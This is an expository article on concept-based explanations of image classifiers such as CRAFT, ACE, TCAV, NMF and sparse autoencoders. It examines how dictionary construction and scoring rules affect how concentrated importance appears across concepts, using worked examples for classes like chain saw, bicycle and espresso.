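# Distribution of importance across concepts in concept-based explanations of image classifiers

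## What it means to explain one class by concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class it has learned. A concept-based explanation breaks the score for one class into evidence from visual patterns and gives each pattern a number for how much it matters. For "espresso", the patterns might include foam, black coffee and the handle of a cup. Researchers use such explanations to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that tends to appear beside it. One or two patterns may account for nearly the whole score, or dozens may each account for a little.

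### The two halves of a classifier

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks trained on it, such as ResNet50. To explain such a network, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) splits it in two at an inner layer. The first half turns an image into an activation, a long list of numbers. The second half turns the activation into logits, the raw scores of the classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) adopts this division from CRAFT.

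The network can be split at any layer, but splitting it after the penultimate layer makes the logit of a class easy to break down. Only one linear step remains, so the logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant, and each term is the contribution of one number. These individual numbers mean little to a person, so concept methods regroup the terms into units that a person can look at.

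### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

The older way to explain a prediction is a heatmap, which colours each part of an image by how strongly it affected the score. A heatmap shows where the influential region is, but not what the network detected there. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". The heatmap marks the influential region but does not explain the mistake. Their method, CRAFT, traces the prediction to two patterns, dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants while they shovel snow from a driveway. The astronaut's trousers apparently resembled ski pants closely enough to contribute to the prediction.

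*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast using an image of a skin lesion. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, produces a diffuse patch of colour. The team's concept-based classifier instead produces a bar chart, shown beside the heatmap, with separate bars for a pigment-like pattern, a lesion boundary and a dark lesion.

Some evidence also suggests that people misread heatmaps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They showed heatmaps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network. People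 answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered two heatmap methods and an artificial task, so it is weak evidence about heatmaps in general.

A heatmap applies to only one image, so anyone who wants to know how a network recognises chain saws must look through many heatmaps and guess what the bright regions have in common. A concept recurs across images, so researchers can average its effect over a whole class and compare it with the effects of other concepts.

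### The chain saw class

The "chain saw" class in CRAFT can illustrate all the definitions. Fel and colleagues collected images that a ResNet50V2 predicted to be chain saws, regardless of their true labels, because they wanted to understand the network, including its mistakes. They cut the images into crops, computed the activation of each crop, and searched for a small set of directions in activation space, called concepts, from which they could approximately rebuild all the activations.

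A direction has no name, so people interpret it by looking at the crops in which it is strongest and describing what those crops share. For chain saws, the concepts appear to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. These labels are human interpretations, and Fel and colleagues admit that some concepts are hard to label.

The full set of concepts is called the dictionary. Fel and colleagues extracted 25 concepts in all their experiments, so the six in their chain saw figure are a selection. Leaving out the other nineteen affects how concentrated the explanation seems, because the chart doesn't show how much importance they hold.

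CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class. Other methods build one dictionary for all classes, so many classes can share a concept. In the shared dictionary of *FaCT* (2025), a concept for fox heads appears in only two classes, while concepts for fur and white shirts appear in a great many.

With a dictionary in hand, an activation $a$ becomes approximately a sum of concepts:

$$a \approx u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_k v_k$$

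Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, and its coefficient $u_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present in this image. Let $w$ be the weights that turn penultimate-layer activations into the chain saw logit. One unit of concept $i$ then changes the logit by $v_i \cdot w$, so the concept contributes $u_i (v_i \cdot w)$ in total. The contributions add up to the logit, apart from the constant term and any part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

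The following figures are invented, for a single photograph and a dictionary of only six concepts:

| Concept | Coefficient | Effect on the logit per unit | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw blade | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Engine | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Vegetation | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Jeans | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Tree trunk | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Human head | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2% |

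Vegetation has the largest coefficient in the table because the picture is full of leaves, but its contribution is small because leaves hardly change the logit. A contribution can also be negative. In CRAFT the coefficients are never negative, but the effect per unit can be, and a concept with a negative effect lowers the logit whenever it is present. The shares in the last column then need another convention, because shares of a total make little sense when some terms are negative.

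An importance score summarizes all this as one number per concept, computed by a stated rule. Local importance is measured on one image, as in the table, and global importance on all the images of a class. The LENS Project, a public website that shows the leading concepts of a ResNet50 for every ImageNet class, uses a rule close to the arithmetic above. According to its *LENS Method* page, a concept's global importance is its average contribution to the logit, so a concept with a score of 30% supplies 30% of the summed logits for the class. CRAFT's chain saw chart uses a different rule, based on how much the output fluctuates when the concepts are randomly turned down. A class's importance profile is its list of scores, usually scaled to sum to one. In the invented example, the profile is concentrated because two of the six concepts hold 80% of the importance.

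### Present without mattering

Concepts need importance scores because the dictionary lists what the activations contain but does not show which concepts the network uses to recognise a class. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the St Bernard, a dog that people often photograph outdoors. A method that tries to rebuild the activations of St Bernard pictures may well need a concept for grass, because grass fills much of the frame. That does not mean grass helps the network to decide that the dog is a St Bernard. The dictionary has to account for everything in the activation, but the logit depends only on the part that the class weights pick out.

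Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, found that the lettering on the van was important to a network's "police van" class and the asphalt under it was not, although asphalt appears in almost every police van picture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, describe a photograph of a cat among cushions. An earlier method, which put the whole activation into words, explained the prediction "cat" by "cushions". When Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto isolated the features that raised the cat logit before putting them into words, the explanation was "whisker spots".

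For "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. A jersey appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked, so the network had learned a real regularity in its data. The human head and the jeans in the chain saw dictionary could be a similar case, since neither is part of a chain saw. Only an importance score can show whether the network relies on them or they are just background.

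Even a high score concerns only one class at a time. Visser and colleagues compared the concepts behind "beagle" with those that separate a beagle from an English foxhound, a breed their network often confuses with it. One concept ranked high for beagles in general but counted for much less in telling the two breeds apart. Several important beagle concepts also raised the foxhound logit, so much of their effect cancelled. An ordinary importance profile explains why the beagle logit is high, but not why the network chose beagle over foxhound, for which importance may be distributed quite differently across the concepts.

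### From hand-picked concepts to automatic ones

Concept-based methods extract concepts and then score them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues built a common framework around these two steps in 2023, but earlier methods already followed them.

In the earliest of these methods, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2018 as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), people did the first step by hand. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the direction that separates them represents the concept. The score is the fraction of zebra pictures whose zebra logit would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. Small collections can be enough, as when TCAV used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine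 to indicate that arms were important to a network's classification of dumbbells.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. An analyst who doesn't suspect that the jerseys matter won't collect pictures of jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues objected for this reason that the choice of concepts brings human bias into the explanation. A hand-picked list may also be incomplete, so nobody can use it to tell how importance for a whole class is divided among concepts.

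Ghorbani and colleagues automated the first step in 2019 with a method called ACE. It cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments at three levels of fineness to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers, treats each remaining group as a concept and scores it with TCAV. The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with human-labelled concepts. But when participants described a concept in one word, on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

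ACE puts each segment into exactly one group. CRAFT dropped that restriction and let one crop contain several concepts in different amounts, which makes a sum like the one above possible. The older methods are still used. For example, *FastCAV* (2025), which introduces a faster way to compute concept directions, tests its results with both TCAV and ACE.

### One dominant concept or twenty

Automatic extraction produces a different list of scored concepts for each class. Fel, Boutin and colleagues looked at which concept scored highest in each individual image. For "lemon", it was the texture of the peel in 90% of the images. The "espresso" images split into several groups, in which the top concept was foam, latte art, transparent cups, the cup handle or the coffee itself. These figures do not measure how much of the logit the top concept supplied, but they suggest that a network may recognise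 one class mainly in one way and another class in several.

Now take two imaginary classes that differ more than these. In the first, one concept holds 80% of the importance. In the second, twenty concepts hold 5% each. The obvious reading is that the classifier has found a single reliable sign for the first class and adds up many weak signs for the second. If so, we can learn something about the classifier from the contrast, such as how easily losing one visual cue would upset its prediction.

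The same contrast could come from the method. CRAFT includes a procedure for breaking a concept that people find unclear into sub-concepts, which Fel and colleagues demonstrate on the class "parachute". If the dominant concept of the first class were split this way, its 80% might become eight concepts with 10% each. The profile would look far more diffuse, although the classifier would compute the same logits. The scoring rule could have a similar effect. TCAV counts how many images a concept pushes towards the class but ignores how strongly, so a strong concept and a weak one can receive the same score. Averaging over images will also make a class look diffuse if each image depends on one concept but that concept varies from image to image, as it seems to for espresso.

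Whether importance is concentrated in a few concepts or spread across many depends on both the classifier and the choices people made in explaining it. The central question is how much each contributes. The earliest of those choices is the dictionary, the set of concepts among which importance can be divided.

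## How concepts are found in a classifier's activations

ACE groups image segments, CRAFT factorises a table of activations, and newer methods train a second neural network. But Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that most extraction methods solve the same problem under different constraints. The constraint and the number of concepts affect how finely a dictionary divides what the classifier has detected, and therefore how many concepts share the importance.

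### One equation for most methods

Suppose a method starts from $n$ image patches. The first half of the classifier turns each patch into an activation of $p$ numbers, and these activations form the rows of a matrix $A$. The method then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

$$A \approx U V^{\mathsf T}$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $V$ is a concept direction, so $V$ is the dictionary. Each row of $U$ holds the concept coefficients of one patch. The product $UV^{\mathsf T}$ computes the sum from the chain saw example for all patches at once. The method chooses $U$ and $V$ to minimize the total squared difference between $A$ and $UV^{\mathsf T}$.

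Different sets of concepts can meet that goal equally well. For example, the activation of a bicycle photograph might contain two units of a front-wheel direction $f$ and two units of a rear-wheel direction $r$. The same activation is also two units of $f + r$ and zero units of $f - r$. If each wheel direction raises the bicycle logit by 1.5 per unit, the first description has two concepts contributing 3 each, while the second has one concept contributing 6 and another contributing nothing. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly and give the same logit. In general, any invertible matrix $M$ turns one solution into another, because $UV^{\mathsf T} = (UM)(M^{-1}V^{\mathsf T})$. Each method adds a constraint that rules out most of these alternatives.

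The class weights do not appear in this problem either, which is why the dictionary for St Bernards includes grass. A few methods work differently. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) lists ConceptSHAP, which searches for directions that maximise a completeness score. This score measures how much of the prediction the concepts can recover together.

### Clusters, components and parts

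ACE clusters activations with k-means, which puts a single 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere. Each patch therefore belongs to exactly one concept, whose direction is the average activation of its group. The reconstructions stay close to activations that the network really produces, but a patch showing a saw blade against leaves has to be assigned to one or the other. If we computed contributions from such a reconstruction, one concept would receive the patch's whole logit, so the profile for that patch would be fully concentrated for any classifier.

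ACE also discards some segments. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, it keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few images. Converting the remaining clusters back into a prediction is difficult, so it is hard to check how much information ACE has lost.

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to one another but lets the coefficients be positive or negative. No other method with the same number of directions can reconstruct the activations more accurately. A related method, CDISCO, uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to compute such directions. Fel and colleagues doubt that right angles suit the activations of a single class, and note that PCA can reconstruct negative values where the network never produces them.

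PCA can also miss features that all the images share, because it describes variation around the average activation. A dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog class may not show up as a component. Over the activations used to fit PCA, each component's coefficients average to zero, so if the final step is linear, the component's average contribution to the class logit is also zero. The average logit comes entirely from the average activation and the constant term. An analyst who averaged signed contributions over the class, as the LENS website does, would therefore get an importance score of zero for every component.

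Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be non-negative. Concepts can then add to an activation but never cancel one another, so NMF tends to describe activations in terms of parts. NMF is a looser form of clustering, and it becomes equivalent to k-means if the directions must also be at right angles. It leaves many coefficients at zero but lets several concepts share a patch.

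Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, used NMF in a method called ICE. A convolutional network has a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, and ICE treats each position as a patch. They observed that adding a concept to PCA adds one direction without changing the others, whereas NMF refits them all. Going from ten concepts to eleven can therefore change every share in an NMF profile, but it doesn't change the first ten contributions in PCA.

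### CRAFT step by step

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues also use NMF, but on crops of the images that the classifier assigns to the class.

1. Cut random crops from the images and resize each crop to the network's input size. ACE instead fills the area around a segment with a uniform grey, which can distort the activations. Many networks already see crops during training.
2. Run the crops through the first half of the network and average over positions, so that each crop gives one list of non-negative numbers. These lists are the rows of $A$.
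3. Run NMF with 25 concepts. The algorithm holds the directions fixed while it solves for the coefficients, then holds the coefficients fixed while it solves for the directions, and repeats.
4. For a new image, keep the dictionary and find the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the image's activation.
5. Score the concepts with Sobol indices, which the next section explains.

Each half of step 3 is an easy problem with a single best value, but alternating between them only reaches a local optimum. The factorisation is also not unique in general. Different starting points can therefore produce somewhat different concepts, and so different shares.

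CRAFT splits an unclear concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. It uses an earlier layer because a classifier has to separate its classes with a single linear step at the end, so it tends to merge the patterns belonging to one class before then. Several distinct patterns at an earlier layer may have become one direction by the penultimate layer. The choice of layer, like the number of concepts, therefore affects how finely a dictionary divides a class.

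Fel and colleagues argue that ICE can also split one concept into two, such as grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom. But ICE puts the activations from all positions into the same matrix without marking where they came from, so such a split would have to come from differences in the activations themselves.

### The 2023 comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF

In 2023 Fel and colleagues compared the three constraints on ten ImageNet classes, with three networks and 16,000 images per class. The results for ResNet50 were:

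| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Instability | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in every column except the share of zeros. Instability measures how much concept directions extracted from different subsets of the images differ after the most similar ones are paired. The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstructed activation lies from the nearest real ones. The order was much the same for EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

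PCA reconstructed the activations most accurately, as the theory guarantees, but its directions changed the most when the images changed. K-means was the most stable and the least accurate. NMF came close to PCA in accuracy and to k-means in stability, so the team adopted it for the rest of their work. NMF's sparsity depended on the network. K-means uses one concept per image, so its 95% zeros imply a dictionary of about 20 concepts. With NMF and a dictionary of the same size, roughly 11 concepts would be active in an average ResNet50 image and only 6 or 7 in an EfficientNetV2 image. Because the method was the same, this difference in spread seems to come from the classifiers.

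The comparison used only ten classes, which are easy to tell apart, and its stability test varied the images but not the network's training. With every method, the dictionary also fails to reconstruct a good part of the activation, and any importance in that part is not assigned to any concept.

In an earlier experiment with 157 participants, Zhang and colleagues found that people had trouble understanding PCA's concepts. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of examples matched it. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three combinations of network and dataset, but clearly beat clustering in only one. PCA was the most accurate dictionary but the least understandable, so there is little reason to use it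 when people need to look at the concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits the same equation but computes the coefficients with a small neural network, the encoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and sets most of the results to zero. A second matrix, which serves as $V$, rebuilds the activation. The SAE in the 2023 framework had only ten concepts, but later ones are much larger and often have more entries than the activation has numbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some with 12,288 entries, sixteen times the 768 numbers in the activation.

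SAE designs differ mainly in how they set coefficients to zero. A ReLU SAE removes negative values, and its training penalises large coefficients. A JumpReLU SAE also removes positive values below a threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values, where $k$ is now the number of active entries, not the dictionary size.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argued in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of design affects which concepts can be isolated, because each design can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. An entry in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE switches on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Entries in a TopK SAE compete to switch on, so the regions where they do can have more flexible shapes, but the SAE uses the same number of entries for a simple concept as for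 a complicated one.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They made two-dimensional clusters of points to represent concepts and scored how well a single entry matched each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on one that could not be separated this way. In a second test, five clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK described a cluster well only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions. The team then built SpaDE, which compares an activation with stored prototypes by distance and lets the number of active entries vary. SpaDE matched both the separable and the inseparable cluster perfectly, but it also seemed to split another cluster in two, which the team describes as a risk of overspecialised entries.

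For the test on real images, each SAE had 200 entries and was trained on activations from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, for ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's entries again matched single classes best, with perfect scores for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. This is weaker evidence than the artificial tests, because the score measures how well an entry matches a whole class, and a good dictionary of parts such as fins, snouts and windows could score badly. The theory also focuses on concepts that exclude one another, but some concepts, such as a wheel and a road, often appear together.

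Still, the general argument is convincing, and it matters for how importance is spread across concepts. With a TopK SAE, the researcher's choice of $k$ limits how many concepts can contribute through any one activation. If $k$ is 8, at most eight concepts can contribute through each activation, even if the classifier combines twenty patterns.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this geometry to derive exact conditions for when ReLU entries can isolate a concept, which they treat as a set of examples. One entry can do so only if a flat boundary separates the examples from everything else. Several entries can do so by all being active at once if no other data point lies inside or on the edge of the smallest convex region around the examples. Some concepts, particularly subtypes within a broader type, fail this condition too, so adding more ReLU entries will not isolate them.

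Their experiments used the same ten image classes, now with the network DINOv3, and review sentences in five categories, one for each star rating. For tench, a combination of five ReLU entries raised the match from 0.45 to 0.77. With ReLU SAEs alone, thirteen of the fifteen categories scored best with more than one entry. When the team also included TopK SAEs, twelve of the fifteen scored best with a single TopK entry. What a person would call one concept may therefore be one entry in one SAE and several in another, even when both SAEs describe the same activations.

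Among ReLU SAEs with similar numbers of active entries, those with larger dictionaries tended to need fewer entries to identify an image class. SAEs with more entries active at once tended to need more. These counts measure how many entries it takes to identify a class, not how many contribute to its logit, but they suggest that dictionary size alone is a poor guide to how finely an SAE divides its concepts.

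### Concepts as subspaces

All the methods described so far represent a concept by a single direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let a concept be a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of several directions. MCD first groups activations that can be closely approximated by linear combinations of one another, even if they lie far apart. It then runs PCA within each group to find directions that span it and estimates how many are needed, so the number can differ between concepts.

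MCD also adds a concept that contains everything outside the subspaces it has found. Every activation then splits exactly into one part per concept, and when the final step is linear, the contributions sum to the logit minus its constant term. MCD's profile includes a separate bar for the leftover importance, which NMF omits.

In the bicycle example, $f$ and $r$ could belong to one two-dimensional wheel concept with a contribution of 6. Describing the subspace by $f + r$ and $f - r$ instead would not change this contribution, because MCD adds up everything inside the subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs significantly fewer concepts than one-directional methods to account for a given fraction of the prediction, and they count the shorter explanation as an advantage. However, the classifier does not necessarily use fewer patterns, since each MCD concept can contain more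 of them.

HU-MCD, a later method in the same family, starts from the regions that the segmentation model SAM marks out in each image. *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes an SAE-based alternative, reports that HU-MCD usually finds broad concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while its own SAEs separate commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and even distinguish landing from flying. This comparison comes from a competing method, but one would expect the difference because HU-MCD clusters whole regions.

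### Splitting a wheel

Researchers choose the number of concepts, since the basic equation doesn't fix it. ICE's experiment with people used 10 per class, and other ICE experiments used 5 to 50. ACE starts with 25 clusters, and CRAFT uses 25 concepts. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that runs ACE, defaults to 10 and lets the user change the number. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues also tried a clustering method that sets the number automatically. It typically returned 30 to 70 clusters per class, which they then had to merge, and they preferred the results of k-means with 25 clusters.

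The number of concepts limits how widely importance can be spread. If the importance shares are non-negative and sum to one, the largest can't be below 10% with ten concepts, or below 4% with twenty-five. Within those limits, the distribution depends on where the boundaries between the dictionary's concepts fall.

To illustrate this with the bicycle example, suppose the wheels contribute 6 to the logit, the frame 2, the handlebar 1 and the road 1. The table gives the shares under three dictionaries that all rebuild the same activation.

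| Part of the image | One concept for both wheels | "Front wheel" and "rear wheel" | Tyre and spokes of each wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 60% | 30% + 30% | 15% + 15% + 15% + 15% |
| Frame | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Handlebar | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Road | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The logit is 10 in every column, and the classifier has not changed. With one wheel concept, the largest share is 60% and two concepts account for 80% of the importance. After the split into front and rear wheel, the largest share is 30% and it takes three concepts to reach 80%. After the second split, it takes five, and the frame becomes the most important concept although its contribution is still 2.

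Whether a method makes the first split depends on the photographs as well as on $k$. If both wheels are always equally visible, their coefficients rise and fall together, so one direction describes them perfectly and splitting them would not reduce the error. If many photographs cut off one wheel, two directions describe the data better than one, and a method will probably separate the wheels if $k$ is large enough. A different choice of photographs could therefore make the same classifier's importance look more spread out across concepts.

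Splitting a concept can also reveal something about the classifier. Suppose the front wheel contributes 5 and the rear wheel 1. After the split, the largest share is still 50%, and we learn that the network relies mostly on the front wheel. If the front wheel contributed 8 and the rear wheel −2, the combined concept would still contribute 6, and we wouldn't see that the rear wheel counts against the class. In the table, however, the two wheels have equal effects, so we learn nothing new from the flatter profile about how the classifier reaches its decision.

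Ghorbani and colleagues reported a real example, in which ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. They left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they belong together as one "ocean" concept. The class can't be called diffuse until that question is answered.

Researchers may split concepts to make them easier for people to understand. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT's sub-concepts by showing people a crop with its original concept and its sub-concept, and asking which fitted the crop better. People chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. In a separate test, people had to find the image that did not belong. Splitting raised their accuracy from 61% to 67% among laypeople and from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, though the second difference could easily be chance. Splitting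 concepts until people find them clear will also tend to make the profiles flatter.

### One dictionary per class or one for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT extract concepts separately for each class. With 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CRAFT would produce 25,000 directions. The space they lie in has only 2,048 dimensions in a ResNet50, so many of the directions must overlap. The wheel concept found for bicycles and the one found for vans are separate directions, even if they look alike to a person.

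The SAEs that Hindupur and colleagues trained on DINOv2 instead used the same 200 entries for ten classes, and FaCT similarly uses one dictionary for all classes. MCD can work either way, depending on which images the user supplies.

Whether a dictionary is built for one class or shared across classes affects how importance is distributed across its concepts. A class dictionary uses all its concepts for the variation within one class, including the backgrounds, so it can distinguish fine details such as front and rear wheels. A shared dictionary of the same size would have to cover every class and would probably have a single concept for wheels. Only a much larger shared dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands of entries, could separate front wheels from rear ones.

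Class dictionaries also have the same length for every class. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that natural scenes contain fewer concepts than city scenes, and suggested adjusting ACE's settings for each class. If they are right, a fixed length of 25 will divide a simple class more finely than a complicated one, and may make importance in the simple class look more spread out than it is. A shared dictionary makes comparisons between classes easier to interpret, because the number of active concepts can differ from class to class and a pattern common to two classes can be the same concept in both. The division into concepts still depends on the mixture of images, however. If a collection has many kinds of aircraft and few bicycles, the method is more likely to separate types of aircraft than parts of a bicycle.

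## How each concept is given an importance score

A dictionary lists the concepts, and a separate rule assigns each one an importance score. In 2023, Fel and colleagues showed that the established rules are attribution methods, the techniques used to make heatmaps, applied to concept coefficients instead of pixels. They derived seven more rules in the same way.

These scores can differ sharply in how concentrated a class's importance appears, even for the same classifier and concepts. In a hypothetical photograph of an espresso, four concepts contribute to the logit: foam adds 4, black coffee 3, the cup handle 2 and the saucer 1.

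### Contributions in the penultimate layer

The chain saw example approximated an activation by a sum of concepts. The exact activation also includes a remainder $r$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

$$a = u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_k v_k + r$$

In the penultimate layer, the logit is $y = a \cdot w + b$, where $w$ holds the class weights and $b$ is a constant. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

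$$y = \sum_i u_i (v_i \cdot w) + r \cdot w + b$$

The contribution of concept $i$ is therefore $c_i = u_i (v_i \cdot w)$, its coefficient times the dot product of its direction and the class weights $w$. The concept raises the logit if the angle between its direction and $w$ is less than 90° and lowers it if the angle is greater. At exactly 90°, the concept has no effect, however much of it the image contains.

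For the espresso, the numbers might be as follows, with all directions of length one and both $r$ and $b$ equal to zero:

| Concept | Coefficient | Effect per unit | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam | 4 | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| Black coffee | 1 | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| Cup handle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| Saucer | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues pointed out in ICE that many convolutional networks meet the linear condition exactly, because they end by averaging over positions and applying one linear layer. The effect per unit is then the same for every image. For earlier layers, ICE averages the effects over images, which gives only an approximation. Averaging over positions also lets Vielhaben and colleagues split each concept's contribution by location, producing a heatmap whose values add up to the concept's bar in the chart.

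The scores usually exclude the remainder, which is the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction from the concepts. Fel and colleagues feed the reconstructed activation, rather than the original, into the second half of the network, so their scores divide the output for the reconstruction among the concepts.

### Gradients and the TCAV score

The simplest score is the gradient $\partial y / \partial u_i$, which is the change in the logit per unit increase in the concept's coefficient. In the penultimate layer it equals $v_i \cdot w$. The gradient shares for the espresso are 10% for foam, 30% for coffee, 20% for the handle and 40% for the saucer. The saucer ranks first although it is barely visible in the photograph, because the gradient measures the effect of adding more of a concept rather than the contribution of the amount already present.

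The TCAV score keeps only the sign of the gradient. For a class with images $X$, it is

$$\text{TCAV}_i = \frac{\text{number of images in } X \text{ with } \nabla y \cdot v_i > 0}{\text{number of images in } X}$$

where $\nabla y$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation. In the penultimate layer, $\nabla y$ is simply $w$ for every image. TCAV is therefore exactly 1 for every concept with a positive effect per unit and exactly 0 for all the others. All four espresso concepts score 1, and if we rescale the scores to sum to one, each gets 25%. Any class whose concepts all have positive effects would look perfectly even, whatever the classifier does. TCAV can take values in between only at earlier layers, where the gradient changes from image to image.

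Kim and colleagues noted that the score depends only on the sign and that a measure could also include the magnitude. They present the score as a measure of how important a concept is to a class, and add a significance test to reject meaningless concept directions. They typically fit the direction 500 times against different random images, and accept the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. The sign is enough for that test, but it doesn't show how large a concept's share of the importance is.

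Even the sign of the gradient can be unreliable when a concept's true effect is close to zero (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, *α-TCAV*, 2026). Small errors in the estimated direction flip the sign, and each flip changes an image's vote from 0 to 1 or back. More example images make the direction more stable but may not make the score more stable, because the votes still flip. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also reports that fitting the direction with the usual linear classifier can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. In a controlled test with artificial birds, noise in the fitted direction made wings look like evidence against the class when they were evidence for it.

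Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard vote with a soft one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$. Here $S$ is the gradient along the concept direction, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. A gradient near zero counts as about one half. With one of their recommended values of $\alpha$, the score is the probability that the concept's true effect is positive.

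This makes borderline concepts more trustworthy, but it does little to show how importance is distributed across concepts. With $\alpha = 1$, the espresso concepts score 0.84, 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00, so their shares run from 22% to 26%. We can be nearly certain that a concept has a positive effect without knowing whether the effect is large.

### Scores based on removing a concept

Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient $u_i$ gives the gradient-times-input score, $u_i \, \partial y / \partial u_i$, which in the penultimate layer is exactly the contribution $c_i$.

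Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the output falls. If $g$ is the second half of the network, written as a function of the concept coefficients, the score is

$$g(u) - g(u \text{ with } u_i = 0)$$

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $u'$, usually all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual coefficients and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$(u_i - u'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial u_i}\big(u' + t(u - u')\big)\, dt$$

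The scores from integrated gradients always sum to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the image, so with a zero baseline, integrated gradients also gives $c_i$. Occlusion gives $c_i$ too, because removing a concept from a sum removes only that concept's term. All three scores give the espresso shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

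They give different scores at earlier layers, where concepts can interact. Suppose that foam and coffee are substitutes, so that either one adds 7 to the logit and both together also add 7. The logit is still 10. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, even though together they supply 7 of the 10. It assigns 67% of the importance to the handle and 33% to the saucer.

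Suppose instead that foam and coffee add 7 only when both are present. Removing either one lowers the logit by 7, so the occlusion scores sum to 17 for a logit of 10, and foam and coffee get 41% each. If the logit changes smoothly as the concepts fade in, for instance in proportion to the product of their strengths, integrated gradients gives foam and coffee 3.5 each, both here and in the previous example. Integrated gradients is the safer choice for an importance profile outside the penultimate layer, though its scores don't show whether two concepts are substitutes or need each other.

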